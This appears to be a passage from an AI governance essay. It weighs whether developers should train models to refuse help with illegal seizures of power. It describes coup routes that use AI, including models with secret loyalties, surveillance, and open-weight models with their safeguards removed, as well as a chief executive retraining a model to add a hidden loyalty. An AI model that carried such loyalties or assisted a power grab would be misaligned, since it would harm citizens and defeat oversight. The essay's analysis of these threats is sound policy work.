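Because the effects may be permanent, campaigners also have reason to be careful about what they ask for. MacAskill worries that when people can design the minds that come after them, they will entrench the moral views of their own time and end the disagreement between generations that has helped to correct mistakes. It would be safer to ask a company to make its models honest about moral uncertainty, or to have them protect people's ability to change course, than to ask it to build in a contested opinion,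 because if that opinion is wrong, the mistake might last a very long time.

### Refusing to help a leader seize power

Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI could remove that obstacle. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several routes to a coup with AI, including systems openly loyal to one person, systems with secret loyalties, and much stronger surveillance.

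A developer could train its models to refuse such help, whoever asks. At first sight, one developer's refusal seems useless, because a leader needs only one willing supplier. The leader could also take an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. That model would be some months behind the best closed ones, but it might be good enough for surveillance.

A coup usually succeeds or fails within days, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. If the model that already runs a government's systems refuses to help during a coup, the leader can't replace it before the coup succeeds or fails. A single company's refusal can therefore meet the first condition even if it has several equally capable rivals.

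A patient leader would test the model for this problem and switch to a more obedient supplier before acting. One company's refusal would then only delay the leader until the switch was complete, and perhaps provide a warning if people noticed that the government was replacing a system because it wouldn't break the law. Such a leader would be left without a supplier only if every capable developer refused. Each company that refuses makes it more important to persuade the rest, and the last one's decision would largely determine whether the leader has a supplier.

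The would-be ruler might also be the head of the AI company. In that case there is no customer who could switch to another supplier, and competitors matter only if they can stop the attempt. A rule against helping with it in the model's guiding document won't be enough, because a chief executive who can order a retraining can have the rule removed or a secret loyalty added. The developer would need to give several people control over training and let outsiders audit its models for hidden loyalties. A chief executive without such plans loses very little by agreeing to this, and would be wise to agree before anyone has a reason to object.
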